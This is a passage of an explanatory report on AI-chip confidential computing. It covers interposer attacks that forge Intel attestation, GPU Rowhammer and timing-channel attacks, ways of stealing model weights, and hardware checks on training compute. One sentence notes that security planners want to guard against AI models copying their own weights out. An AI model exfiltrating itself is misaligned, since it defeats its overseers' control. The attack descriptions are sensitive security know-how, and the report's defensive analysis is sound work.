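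The interposer records only encrypted data, but both companies encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing what they are. When a program looks up different values depending on the digits of a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal the key. The encryption between processor and GPU doesn't have this weakness, because it uses a counter to encrypt each message differently.

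Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server design can protect up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues describe its weaker, deterministic encryption as a trade-off for the larger capacity.

On the Intel machine, they observed a single signing operation and extracted a key that Intel's attestation system relies on. The machine had every security update, and Intel's system rated it "UpToDate", the highest status. With this key, they could sign a TDX attestation for any computer, with any contents they chose. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The post adds that the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's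 highest trust level.

The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the encrypted data from someone recording the memory connection.

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers, but on third-generation Xeon servers with older DDR4 memory. Both targeted SGX, an Intel technology that protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines. WireTap became public four weeks before TEE.fail. It also cost under $1,000, and it extracted a signing key in less than 45 minutes. TEE.fail matters more for AI because it also breaks TDX, which NVIDIA's confidential mode can rely on to protect the virtual machine.

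### Borrowing another GPU's report

Chuang and colleagues then tested what a forged Intel attestation could do to a customer who also checks the GPU. They attacked dstack, software from the confidential-computing company Phala that runs applications in TDX virtual machines. They chose two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

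The GPU report in this attack was genuine, but it came from a GPU in another computer. Chuang and colleagues carried out the attack without extracting any of the GPU's keys. The nonce did not prevent it, because an attacker can forward the nonce to a real GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's report.

Nothing in the NVIDIA report tied it to the virtual machine that presented it, so the customer relied on the processor's attestation to trust that the virtual machine would query the right GPU. An attacker who can forge that attestation can have the virtual machine's software present any GPU's report as its own.

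Such a tie would have stopped the researchers from borrowing a report, but it would not have restored the customer's privacy. An attacker could have attached a real H100 to the fake virtual machine and switched on confidential mode. The GPU would then have agreed on encryption keys with software the attacker controlled, so the attacker could have read all the traffic. The tie would mainly have added the price of access to an H100 to an attack that cost under $1,000.

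It is unclear whether NVIDIA has since tied the GPU's report to the virtual machine, but Nertney and Gilson's June 2026 talk shows that the company knows about the general problem.

### Why the makers will not fix it

In response to TEE.fail, Intel said it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update could not change how current processors encrypt memory. The affected servers will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

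NVIDIA still named protection against interposers as a goal in August 2025, but its June 2026 threat model excludes physical attacks. TEE.fail became public between those dates and may explain the change.

The makers' position is easier to defend for a large cloud company than for a server in someone's home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. An attacker would have to get equipment past these, install it on a running server and leave no trace. But the defence then depends entirely on the building's security, since an insider with a briefcase of equipment could carry out the attack in 15 minutes.

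Many blockchain projects had no such defence, because they let anyone join with their own hardware if it passed attestation. According to the same post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other checks on who could join or added them afterwards. A company trying to evade a rule about its own chips would, like those hardware owners, have unlimited physical access to them.

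### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

If a processor cannot resist an attacker with physical access, a customer can at least try to find out who has that access. An ordinary attestation does not include this information. According to the Ritual post, Google publishes the firmware for its TDX virtual machines, so anyone could run it on their own server and produce an attestation that looks as if it came from Google.

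*Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, compares two ways to produce "Proof of Cloud", meaning cryptographic evidence that a confidential workload is running on hardware in a known provider's facility.

Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsement. When a provider installs a server, the processor generates an identifier, and the provider signs a statement that this identifier belongs to its fleet. The processor includes the identifier in every attestation, so a customer can check it against the provider's statement. If an attacker steals a machine's signing key, the provider can reset the processor to create a new identifier. The provider then endorses only the new one, and forgeries under the old identifier fail the check.

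Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), developed at the research company Flashbots, adds a second root of trust, the server's Trusted Platform Module, and the customer checks that this module and the processor report matching measurements. DCEA also limits how long the machine may take to respond, which makes it harder to forward the requests to a distant computer. Unlike Intel's scheme, it also checks the hypervisor, but it takes more work to install. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach work with Flashbots and have an interest in DCEA's success, though they acknowledge that the simpler Intel scheme may be enough when a single company owns and runs the servers.

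A customer could also keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a stricter option that some blockchain projects were already building. One effort, also called Proof of Cloud, relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a particular machine, which would be hard to do for thousands of servers.

Deployment was at an early stage in the first half of 2026. According to the Ritual post, Intel had published its specification but not the tools to use it, and no equivalent existed for AMD's SEV-SNP. Microsoft's Azure cloud already signed a statement that a virtual machine was running on its servers. Google did not yet do this for ordinary TDX virtual machines but was reportedly working on it.

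All these schemes share the weakness of relying on the provider's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data-centre operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would still pass until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its list. The schemes therefore help a customer who trusts the operator and fears outsiders, but offer much less protection against the operator itself.

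### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks use software to change data that the attacker has no permission to access. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charges in nearby rows enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the machine.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. A team at the University of Toronto made AI models less accurate by flipping bits in their weights on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues from the same group took control of the whole GPU by targeting its page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, so a flipped bit in the right place can give a program access to all of that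 memory.

With this access, an ordinary program on the A6000 could read another program's cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. It could alter the code that runs AI models, which cut the accuracy of some from as high as 80% to zero. It also exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain full control of the host.

GPUBreach worked only with error correction turned off. NVIDIA recommends turning it on, but it uses about 6% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

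Turning on error correction is no longer enough to protect the A6000 from bit-flipping attacks. For every 16 bytes of data, the card seems to store one extra byte for error correction, which can repair one flipped bit and detect two. But three flipped bits can look like a single error somewhere else, so the card "repairs" the wrong bit and carries on with corrupted data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further attack by the Toronto group, which caused so many flips that some fell close enough together to defeat the correction.

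| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 | Error correction during the attack | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Less accurate AI models |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | Access to all GPU memory, control of the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | On | Control of the host, repeated crashes |

The flip counts in the table all come from tests without error correction. GPUThor also caused flips on three related cards, the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. With error correction on, the researchers needed about four days to find usable flips on their A6000, and then could gain access to its memory in under two minutes. They could also crash the card about once an hour.

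NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG, a group that coordinates shared computing for research, reports in *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) that NVIDIA advises owners to combine error correction with an IOMMU. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host.

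The GPUThor results show that the card's error detection can limit attacks but doesn't prevent them all. Lin and colleagues used two kinds of memory error to take over the host. When the card detected an error, it shut down within about 10 milliseconds, and their attack succeeded in that time only with the IOMMU off. When three bit flips went undetected, they gained control of the host even with the IOMMU on. They found only one such set of flips on the protected card, so this version may be hard to repeat on other cards.

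### Do the bit flips threaten data-centre chips?

All the cards that GPUBreach and GPUThor attacked with real bit flips use GDDR6 memory, which sits outside the GPU's package. Large AI accelerators use HBM, where the evidence is thin but so far reassuring. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none in the one gigabyte of A30 memory it tested. Both are HBM cards from the Ampere generation, which came before the H100.

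Finding no bit flips on two older cards does not show that an H100 or a B300 is safe. The HBM3 in newer GPUs has error correction inside the memory chips, which should make the attack harder but not impossible, according to *GPUHammer*. Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach paper also notes that NVIDIA's 2025 notice on Rowhammer suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. NVIDIA nonetheless recommends its data-centre products to customers who need more protection.

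Confidential mode gives some protection because it assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, so an attacker in another virtual machine has no memory on that GPU from which to disturb the victim's. *GPUHammer* concludes that this prevents its attacks between customers, while the GPUBreach paper lists the effect of confidential mode as "unknown". These positions are compatible because GPUBreach also works when only one customer uses the GPU. Untrusted code that a customer runs inside a confidential virtual machine might still put that customer at risk.

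A customer might also attack the GPU's own firmware. The GSP's main firmware sits in GPU memory, and the GPU checks it as it loads. If a customer could flip bits in it afterwards, the GPU might run altered firmware while its attestation still showed the approved version. None of the three papers reports testing this. The attack would matter most if the firmware enforced a rule on the customer.

### Timing signals between neighbouring GPUs

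GPUs in the same server can share the host's memory, so giving each customer a separate GPU doesn't fully isolate them. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that one customer could use this to learn about another's language model. The attacker repeatedly times their own GPU's reads from host memory, which slow down slightly when the other customer's GPU writes to many different parts of the same memory.

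The attacker needs an ordinary account and a GPU in the same server, but no physical access or administrator rights. The attacker can use the delays to tell when the neighbour's model is producing text and for how long, and so estimate the length of each answer. When the attack could separate one answer from the next, as it did in six of nine tests on larger models, the estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly.

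Song and colleagues could also sometimes tell whether a model had refused a request, because some models give shorter answers when they refuse. For one small model, they were right about 95% of the time, with refusals and ordinary answers weighted equally. But the attack was unreliable on Llama 3.1 8B and did not work on Mistral 7B, which usually answered at full length instead of refusing.

This attack does not reveal the weights. Someone who had already placed malicious software beside the model could use the same delays to send data out, but at only about 20 bits per second. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds at that rate, while sending a 60-gigabyte model would take about 760 years. The key could be useful to an attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the model.

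The tests used RTX 6000 Ada cards and two kinds of RTX PRO Blackwell cards, none of which has HBM. The lack of HBM makes little difference in principle, because the signal comes from the host's memory rather than the GPU's. How a model uses host memory matters much more. The attack worked on models that kept part of their data in host memory and wrote to it constantly. It failed in all four tests of a more typical set-up, in which the serving program vLLM wrote to host memory in short bursts.

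Song and colleagues demonstrated the signal between ordinary programs, containers and user accounts, so it is unclear whether it would still appear in confidential mode. In one of their tests, copying data through an intermediate buffer removed the signal. Confidential mode also sends data through a staging buffer, which might have the same effect.

A cloud company can almost eliminate the signal by placing customers on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to the host's memory. A neighbour on the same controller slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for one on a different controller. This defence depends on the cloud company being honest. A dishonest one would not need the attack, because it controls the host and can watch the timing of the encrypted traffic directly. NVIDIA does not promise to hide that timing in its threat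 model.

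## How far do these features keep model weights from being stolen?

A thief stealing a model's weights does not have to break the chip's protection if another route is easier. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of these methods against real targets. RAND also cites news reports of leaks at Meta and Mistral, and counts at least one as the permanent loss of a leading model.

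The security features in AI chips affect only some of the ways model weights can be stolen, and strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another.

| Route | What the chip's features do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue cloud administrator | Mostly stop it | The host handles only encrypted weights and cannot read the protected memory |
| Malware on the host | Mostly stop it | The malware has the same limited view as the administrator |
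| Tapped cable | Depends on the cable | Confidential mode encrypts PCIe traffic, but NVLink traffic only on Blackwell and later; a tap on the processor's memory can defeat attestation |
| Stolen disks | Help a little | Ordinary encryption protects the file, and attestation helps keep the key off the host |
| Flaw in the serving software | Almost nothing | The attacker's code runs where the weights are in plaintext |
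| Insider who controls the signed software or the keys | Hinder it at most | The insider can approve a program that leaks the weights |
| Unprotected copies elsewhere | Nothing | The thief never touches the protected machine |
| Copying the model's behaviour through its outputs | Nothing | The thief uses answers that the model is supposed to give |

The features work best against attacks by the host's own software, but they fall short of the "absolute IP protection from the host" that NVIDIA promises in its documentation for confidential containers. NVIDIA itself lists exclusions, and outsiders have found that the H100 leaks timing and message headers. Gu and colleagues conclude that confidential mode secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". The weights are bulk data, so by this account they are protected.

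Stolen disks remain a long-term risk even if the thief cannot read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that a thief could keep the encrypted weights until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. Changing the key after the theft would not protect the stolen copy.

Unprotected copies of model weights may be easier to steal than anything on a disk in a data centre. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. The speaker expected this to become less common.

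### Flaws inside the protected machine

The serving software, which takes in prompts and returns answers, usually runs inside the protected area, where it can use the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how it reads its input could let an attacker run their own code there. Every other component in that area, including the operating system and the AI programming library, could also have bugs. The hardware would not distinguish the attacker's code from the owner's program, and the attestation from start-up would still be valid.

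One remedy is to make the trusted part as small as possible. In a design Anthropic described in 2025, only a small program called a loader can decrypt the weights. The loader runs in a separate virtual machine and looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. The main inference server changes often, but it never receives decrypted weights, so a bug there should not expose them. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed the code.

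Approved programs might still leak the weights when run in combination. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call this a composition attack and write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. For example, one approved program might copy data between two areas of GPU memory, and another might return whatever is in the area for finished answers. An attacker could use the first to copy the weights into that area, then run the second to send them out.

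Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the accelerator's firmware attests the sequence of tasks as well as each task. Alternatively, the owner could allow only a few large, merged programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This would not require the chip maker's help, but would make the software harder to build.

### Insiders with keys

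Anyone who can edit the key broker's policy can get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds themselves to the key policy and decrypts the file without having to attack the GPU.

Where the key is stored changes who could do this:

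- **The cloud company's key service** is the most convenient choice, but the company itself could bypass the policy.
- **The model owner's own server** keeps the key away from the cloud company. The owner then has to build a secure key service and connect it to the protected machines over an outside network.
- **A key service inside the trusted execution environment (TEE)** means the key never leaves protected hardware. But some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously to avoid losing the key.

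An insider could also attack the software before anyone signs it. Someone who controls the build system can add code that leaks the weights, and the protected machine will still pass attestation because it is running the approved version. To catch this, several parties can build the program from the same source code and compare the results. The owner must also remove old versions from the policy. Otherwise, an attacker could run a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation and receive the key.

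Attestation still helps against insiders because it reduces the number of people who can steal the weights without help. An engineer who maintains the host can no longer steal them alone, and one who writes the loader needs colleagues to approve any change to it. RAND recommends that at least two people approve every update to sensitive code and that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. But some of its experts considered tight limits on access unnecessary or impractical, and much existing software for debugging and studying models requires full access to the weights.

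### Limiting how much data can leave

RAND also recommends limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which could slow a thief who had got past the other defences. At one of its example limits, 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years. A thief could compress the weights or take only part of the model, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one. Copying that tenth would still take more than 28 years.

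A limit on output also restricts the model's answers to users. For strong protection, RAND suggests a hardware limit on total output of around 5% of the weights' size per year. For a terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the model could produce only about 400 tokens per second for all its users combined. A single B300 produced ten times as many in Yin and Wang's test, though with a smaller model. A developer could run many separate copies, each with its own limit, but serving a popular chatbot this way would be very expensive.

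Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. The limits seem much more practical for a model that a developer keeps for its own research than for one with millions of users.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The copier never gets the original weights but may get a model with many of the same abilities. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Confidential mode would not have prevented this, because encryption protects an answer only until it reaches the customer, who may be the copier.

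To counter distillation, developers can limit requests per account and look for unusual patterns across many accounts, but they need to see the requests to do this well. Confidential computing can make the requests harder to see. In NVIDIA's design for a model at a customer's site, the customer decides what to log, and the model's developer cannot access the operational logs. The developer would therefore need to put its distillation checks inside the protected software. Anthropic has suggested a similar safety check, in which the loader would run a request only after a safety classifier had signed it.

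Someone could also steal the knowledge needed to train a similar model, and chip features offer little protection against that. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge and notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

### Why it matters who runs the machine

NVIDIA offers confidential computing in three forms. Confidential virtual machines and confidential containers both keep the host's administrators out, and differ mainly in whether they protect a whole virtual machine or a smaller software package. The third form, confidential bare metal, gives an AI developer a dedicated machine whose owner can't access the running model, though the developer's own administrators can.

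**A laboratory using its own servers** has the least to gain from these features. Its administrators are its own employees, and confidential bare metal does not protect the weights from a dishonest one. The laboratory could instead use confidential virtual machines and have a separate team control the keys. An administrator would then need that team's help or a flaw in the system to steal the weights. Because the laboratory controls the building, it can guard against the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their security claims.

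**A laboratory renting from a cloud company** gains more, because the company's staff could otherwise read the weights. With confidential mode, a stolen administrator password should no longer be enough to steal them, provided the laboratory keeps its encryption keys elsewhere. The laboratory still depends on the cloud company to guard the building.

**A model at a customer's site** depends most on confidential mode. The customer owns the machine, can spend months attacking it in private and may benefit from stealing the model. Encryption keeps the customer's administrators from simply copying the weights. But NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its threat model, including TEE.fail, which can forge the processor attestation that this arrangement relies on. A developer who would be badly hurt by losing a model should not install it at the sites of customers who might attempt such an attack.

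NVIDIA nevertheless promotes confidential computing as a way to protect model weights on customers' premises, and reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use it for this on Blackwell GPUs. This may still make commercial sense for the two companies, since many customers would not risk a lawsuit or the loss of their supplier's trust to steal a model that will soon be out of date.

### How capable is the attacker?

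RAND defines five security levels, each for a more capable class of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of added protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted storage and transfers, records of all access |
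| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, fewer copies |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

Confidential computing first appears at SL4, qualified as "when available". The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the GPU versions were not ready for production.

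RAND sets three conditions for using confidential computing at SL4. The TEE must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created inside it and never leave, and it must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. NVIDIA does not promise that its current products resist physical attacks. The usual key broker does not meet the second condition, because it stores the key outside the TEE and sends it in. The third depends mostly on the developer's software. A laboratory that only switches on confidential mode therefore falls well short of SL4.

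SL4 also calls for four independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail. Confidential mode could be one of these layers. SL5 calls for eight, and RAND considered that level impossible to reach in 2024.

Thiergart and colleagues are working on SL5 with a group that includes security staff from AI companies. They want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The attacker they plan for has about 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. They also want to guard against AI models that try to copy themselves out, which they treat as a kind of insider threat. The first draft contains no measures specifically for this.

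A March 2026 draft proposes keeping model weights in "weight enclaves" on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would be in a single building, with shielded racks and a physical limit on outgoing data. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips do not meet their requirements. On Blackwell, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted environment in the server's processor. They want the accelerator to handle both itself, so that a compromised processor would not expose the weights. They also want tamper protection for the accelerator's computing circuits and memory. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers would have to request them long before the chips go on sale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level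 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the wider problem.

Their main example is a laboratory that uses AI to automate its own research. Most of a model's value might then come from internal use, so the laboratory could accept an isolated network that would be useless for a public chatbot.

### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for much of what confidential mode now offers. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove their identity and weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU. Ideally, only authorised parties' GPUs could decrypt them. The paper called the technology "still nascent" and expected GPU versions to have flaws, as CPU versions had.

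OpenAI's later statements give less detail about the hardware. In its plans for data centres abroad, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" without explaining what that includes. Its job advertisement for a Hardware Platform Security Architect mentions "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements", which suggests that OpenAI is still interested but not that it has deployed anything.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the measures include encrypting weights at rest and in transit and requiring approval from several people. These help protect against stolen disks and lone insiders, but they do not protect weights in use.

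Anthropic described its 2025 design as early research and said it was too soon to predict what it would build. Not all of its accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so it planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. That design would give less protection against a rogue cloud administrator than NVIDIA's confidential virtual machines, which do not require trust in the hypervisor.

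Some other companies already sell confidential inference. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses Intel's attestation service. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that such systems can protect both users and developers, because a thief would have to break the same protections to steal either the prompts or the weights.

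Much less is known about training. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes in general terms how the company secures its training supercomputers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarises the main parts as identity checks, restricted permissions, separated networks and secure storage for passwords and keys. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its leading models in confidential mode.

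Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave training out of their design. They note that if a model is trained outside a TEE, the finished weights exist in plaintext before anyone encrypts them for confidential inference. The developer can protect the training servers by other means and then destroy the plaintext copy, or train the model inside a TEE. Training inside a TEE would avoid exposing the weights in this way, but how much it would slow training across many servers is still unknown.

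## What could a chip prove about the work it does?

The features that keep a developer's weights secret also hide the developer's work from anyone trying to check it. Some rules already depend on how much computation that work involves. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (roughly, additions and multiplications). From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

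An H100's attestation report identifies the chip and its firmware, but doesn't show how many operations a training run used or which tests a model passed. Before the H100 was released, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that hardware could help organisations support their claims about their use of computing power, and named precise measurement of that use as one of the tools to develop.

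*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the claims an inspector might want to check into three groups. The first is about the amount of computation, such as whether a run stayed below a legal threshold. The second is about the kind of work, such as whether a chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. The third is about details, such as whether the training data included material on weapons or whether the developer ran a promised safety test.

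### What the attestation leaves out

An attestation would have to cover the developer's own programs to show what a chip computed. The processor's attestation can include the software in a confidential virtual machine, but that software sends the GPU a stream of kernels, which the GPU's report does not record. *WarpGuard* (2026), by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, states that existing methods check a GPU program only when it loads. After that check, an attacker could exploit a memory bug to make an unaltered program run its instructions in an unintended order, or launch one approved program in place of another.

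WarpGuard is a prototype that monitors programs as they run. It records the path that each group of 32 threads takes through a kernel and compares it with a map of the permitted paths. It also checks that the processor launched the right kernel with the right settings. So far it runs on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices. Its checks depend on an uncompromised operating system and GPU driver, both of which a developer under inspection would control.

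An inspector who wants to know the size of a training run needs an operation count that the owner cannot change. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and link traffic. But these counters were meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter. Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters. An inspector would need firmware that hid the running count from the host, kept it across resets and signed only the total.

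O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including clock cycles, energy and memory traffic. Clock cycles are relatively easy to track securely, but they include time when the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data, so they give only an upper limit on the number of operations. Ansari also describes a proposal called FlexHEG, which puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. This processor could count operations, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

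Counts from individual chips are useful only if the inspector knows which chips took part in the run, because the developer could otherwise report only some of them. Hopper and Blackwell can both now protect eight GPUs together, so Ansari's statement, citing a 2025 source, that confidential computing does not yet support several GPUs working together is out of date. Yin and Wang also started two confidential virtual machines with four B300s each on the same server, and the GPUs in both passed attestation. Ansari's wider point still holds for large training runs, because no one has publicly demonstrated attestation that ties together GPUs across many servers.

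The inspector also needs a history of the weights, because a developer could split one long run into several shorter ones, each starting from the previous run's weights and staying below the threshold. An accurate count for the final run would not reveal this.

Finally, no chip can prove that its owner has no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats ruling out undeclared computing as a separate task from checking the work that a developer declares. Inspectors would have to account for all the computing time in known data centres and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection.

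### Keeping a record of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips save traces of training for an inspector to check later. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip and copy the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It would also compute a fingerprint of the weights and either keep it on the chip or send a signed copy to a server that the inspector trusts. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in different weights just before each snapshot.

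The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved weights. An inspector who found a fingerprint of a model's weights on a chip would ask for the transcript that led to those weights. If the owner had trained a forbidden model, they would have to hand over the incriminating transcript or fake one that produced the same weights.

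Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would cost as much as the original. The inspector could instead pick a few short segments, start from the saved weights W_i, and train for k steps on the stated data. The result, W′_{i+k}, should be close to the next saved weights, W_{i+k}:

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

The check needs the small tolerance ε because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time it runs on real hardware. To protect the owner's secrets, the check would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector would see whether the transcript passed, but not the data or weights.

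The inspector would not need to visit every chip. Suppose a rule forbids runs above 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that. Snapshots from the first half prove nothing, because the company could have stopped at the limit. The second half would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year at full speed, or 4% of the company's chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence from the past month, and the chance that n inspections all miss is:

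(1 − 0.038)^n

The chance of missing a violation falls to 10% after about 59 inspections, or five a month for a year. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that the same company would need about 24,300 inspections a year if the rule covered runs as small as that of GPT-3, the 2020 language model. Monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 operations would take roughly 230 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

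The design's biggest unsolved problem is detecting false transcripts. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier method that lets a company prove it trained a model, but other researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. An inspector would face a harder task, because a cheating owner knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run.

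Shavit suggests several defences against forgery. Owners could be required to generate the starting weights from a short random seed, so that they couldn't pass off half-trained weights as a fresh start. They could also be required to commit to their data and settings before training, when they don't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Committing in advance works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model produces some of the data during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat couldn't be sure a forgery would pass.

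The firmware also has to find the weights in memory and distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt from logging.

### A claim about one training run

Two later proposals put more emphasis on the chip's own security hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes putting a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would ensure that the chip ran valid, up-to-date firmware, which could then attest to facts such as the amount of computation in a run. In the second, by O'Gara and colleagues, a meter records the chip's activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the chip signs the reading the same way it signs an attestation report.

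In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could build such a system in 18 months to four years. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that on-chip metering still needed research and development, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes.

Suppose a company with such chips claims, "We trained this model from scratch on these 10,000 H100s in 90 days, using fewer than 10^26 operations." An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so 10,000 of them running at full speed for 90 days would perform about 7.8 × 10^25. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the maximum to 1.6 × 10^26. The chips could therefore have exceeded the limit, so a meter would help the inspector check the claim. Suppose the company has meters, and their signed totals add up to 4 × 10^25.

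The claim still depends on all the assumptions in this table.

| Assumption | Evidence that could support it | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| The readings come from 10,000 genuine H100s | The maker's certificates and a fresh nonce for each chip | Yes, if nobody has extracted the chips' keys |
| Each chip counted correctly for all 90 days | A protected meter that the owner cannot reset | No |
| The chips ran the declared training program | Attestation of the virtual machine and of the GPU's kernels | Only for the virtual machine |
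| No other chips contributed to the run | Attested links between all the chips | Not across servers |
| Training began from fresh weights | Weight snapshots and a verified transcript | No |
| The company has no undeclared chips | A register of chips, inspections and intelligence | Not from the chip itself |
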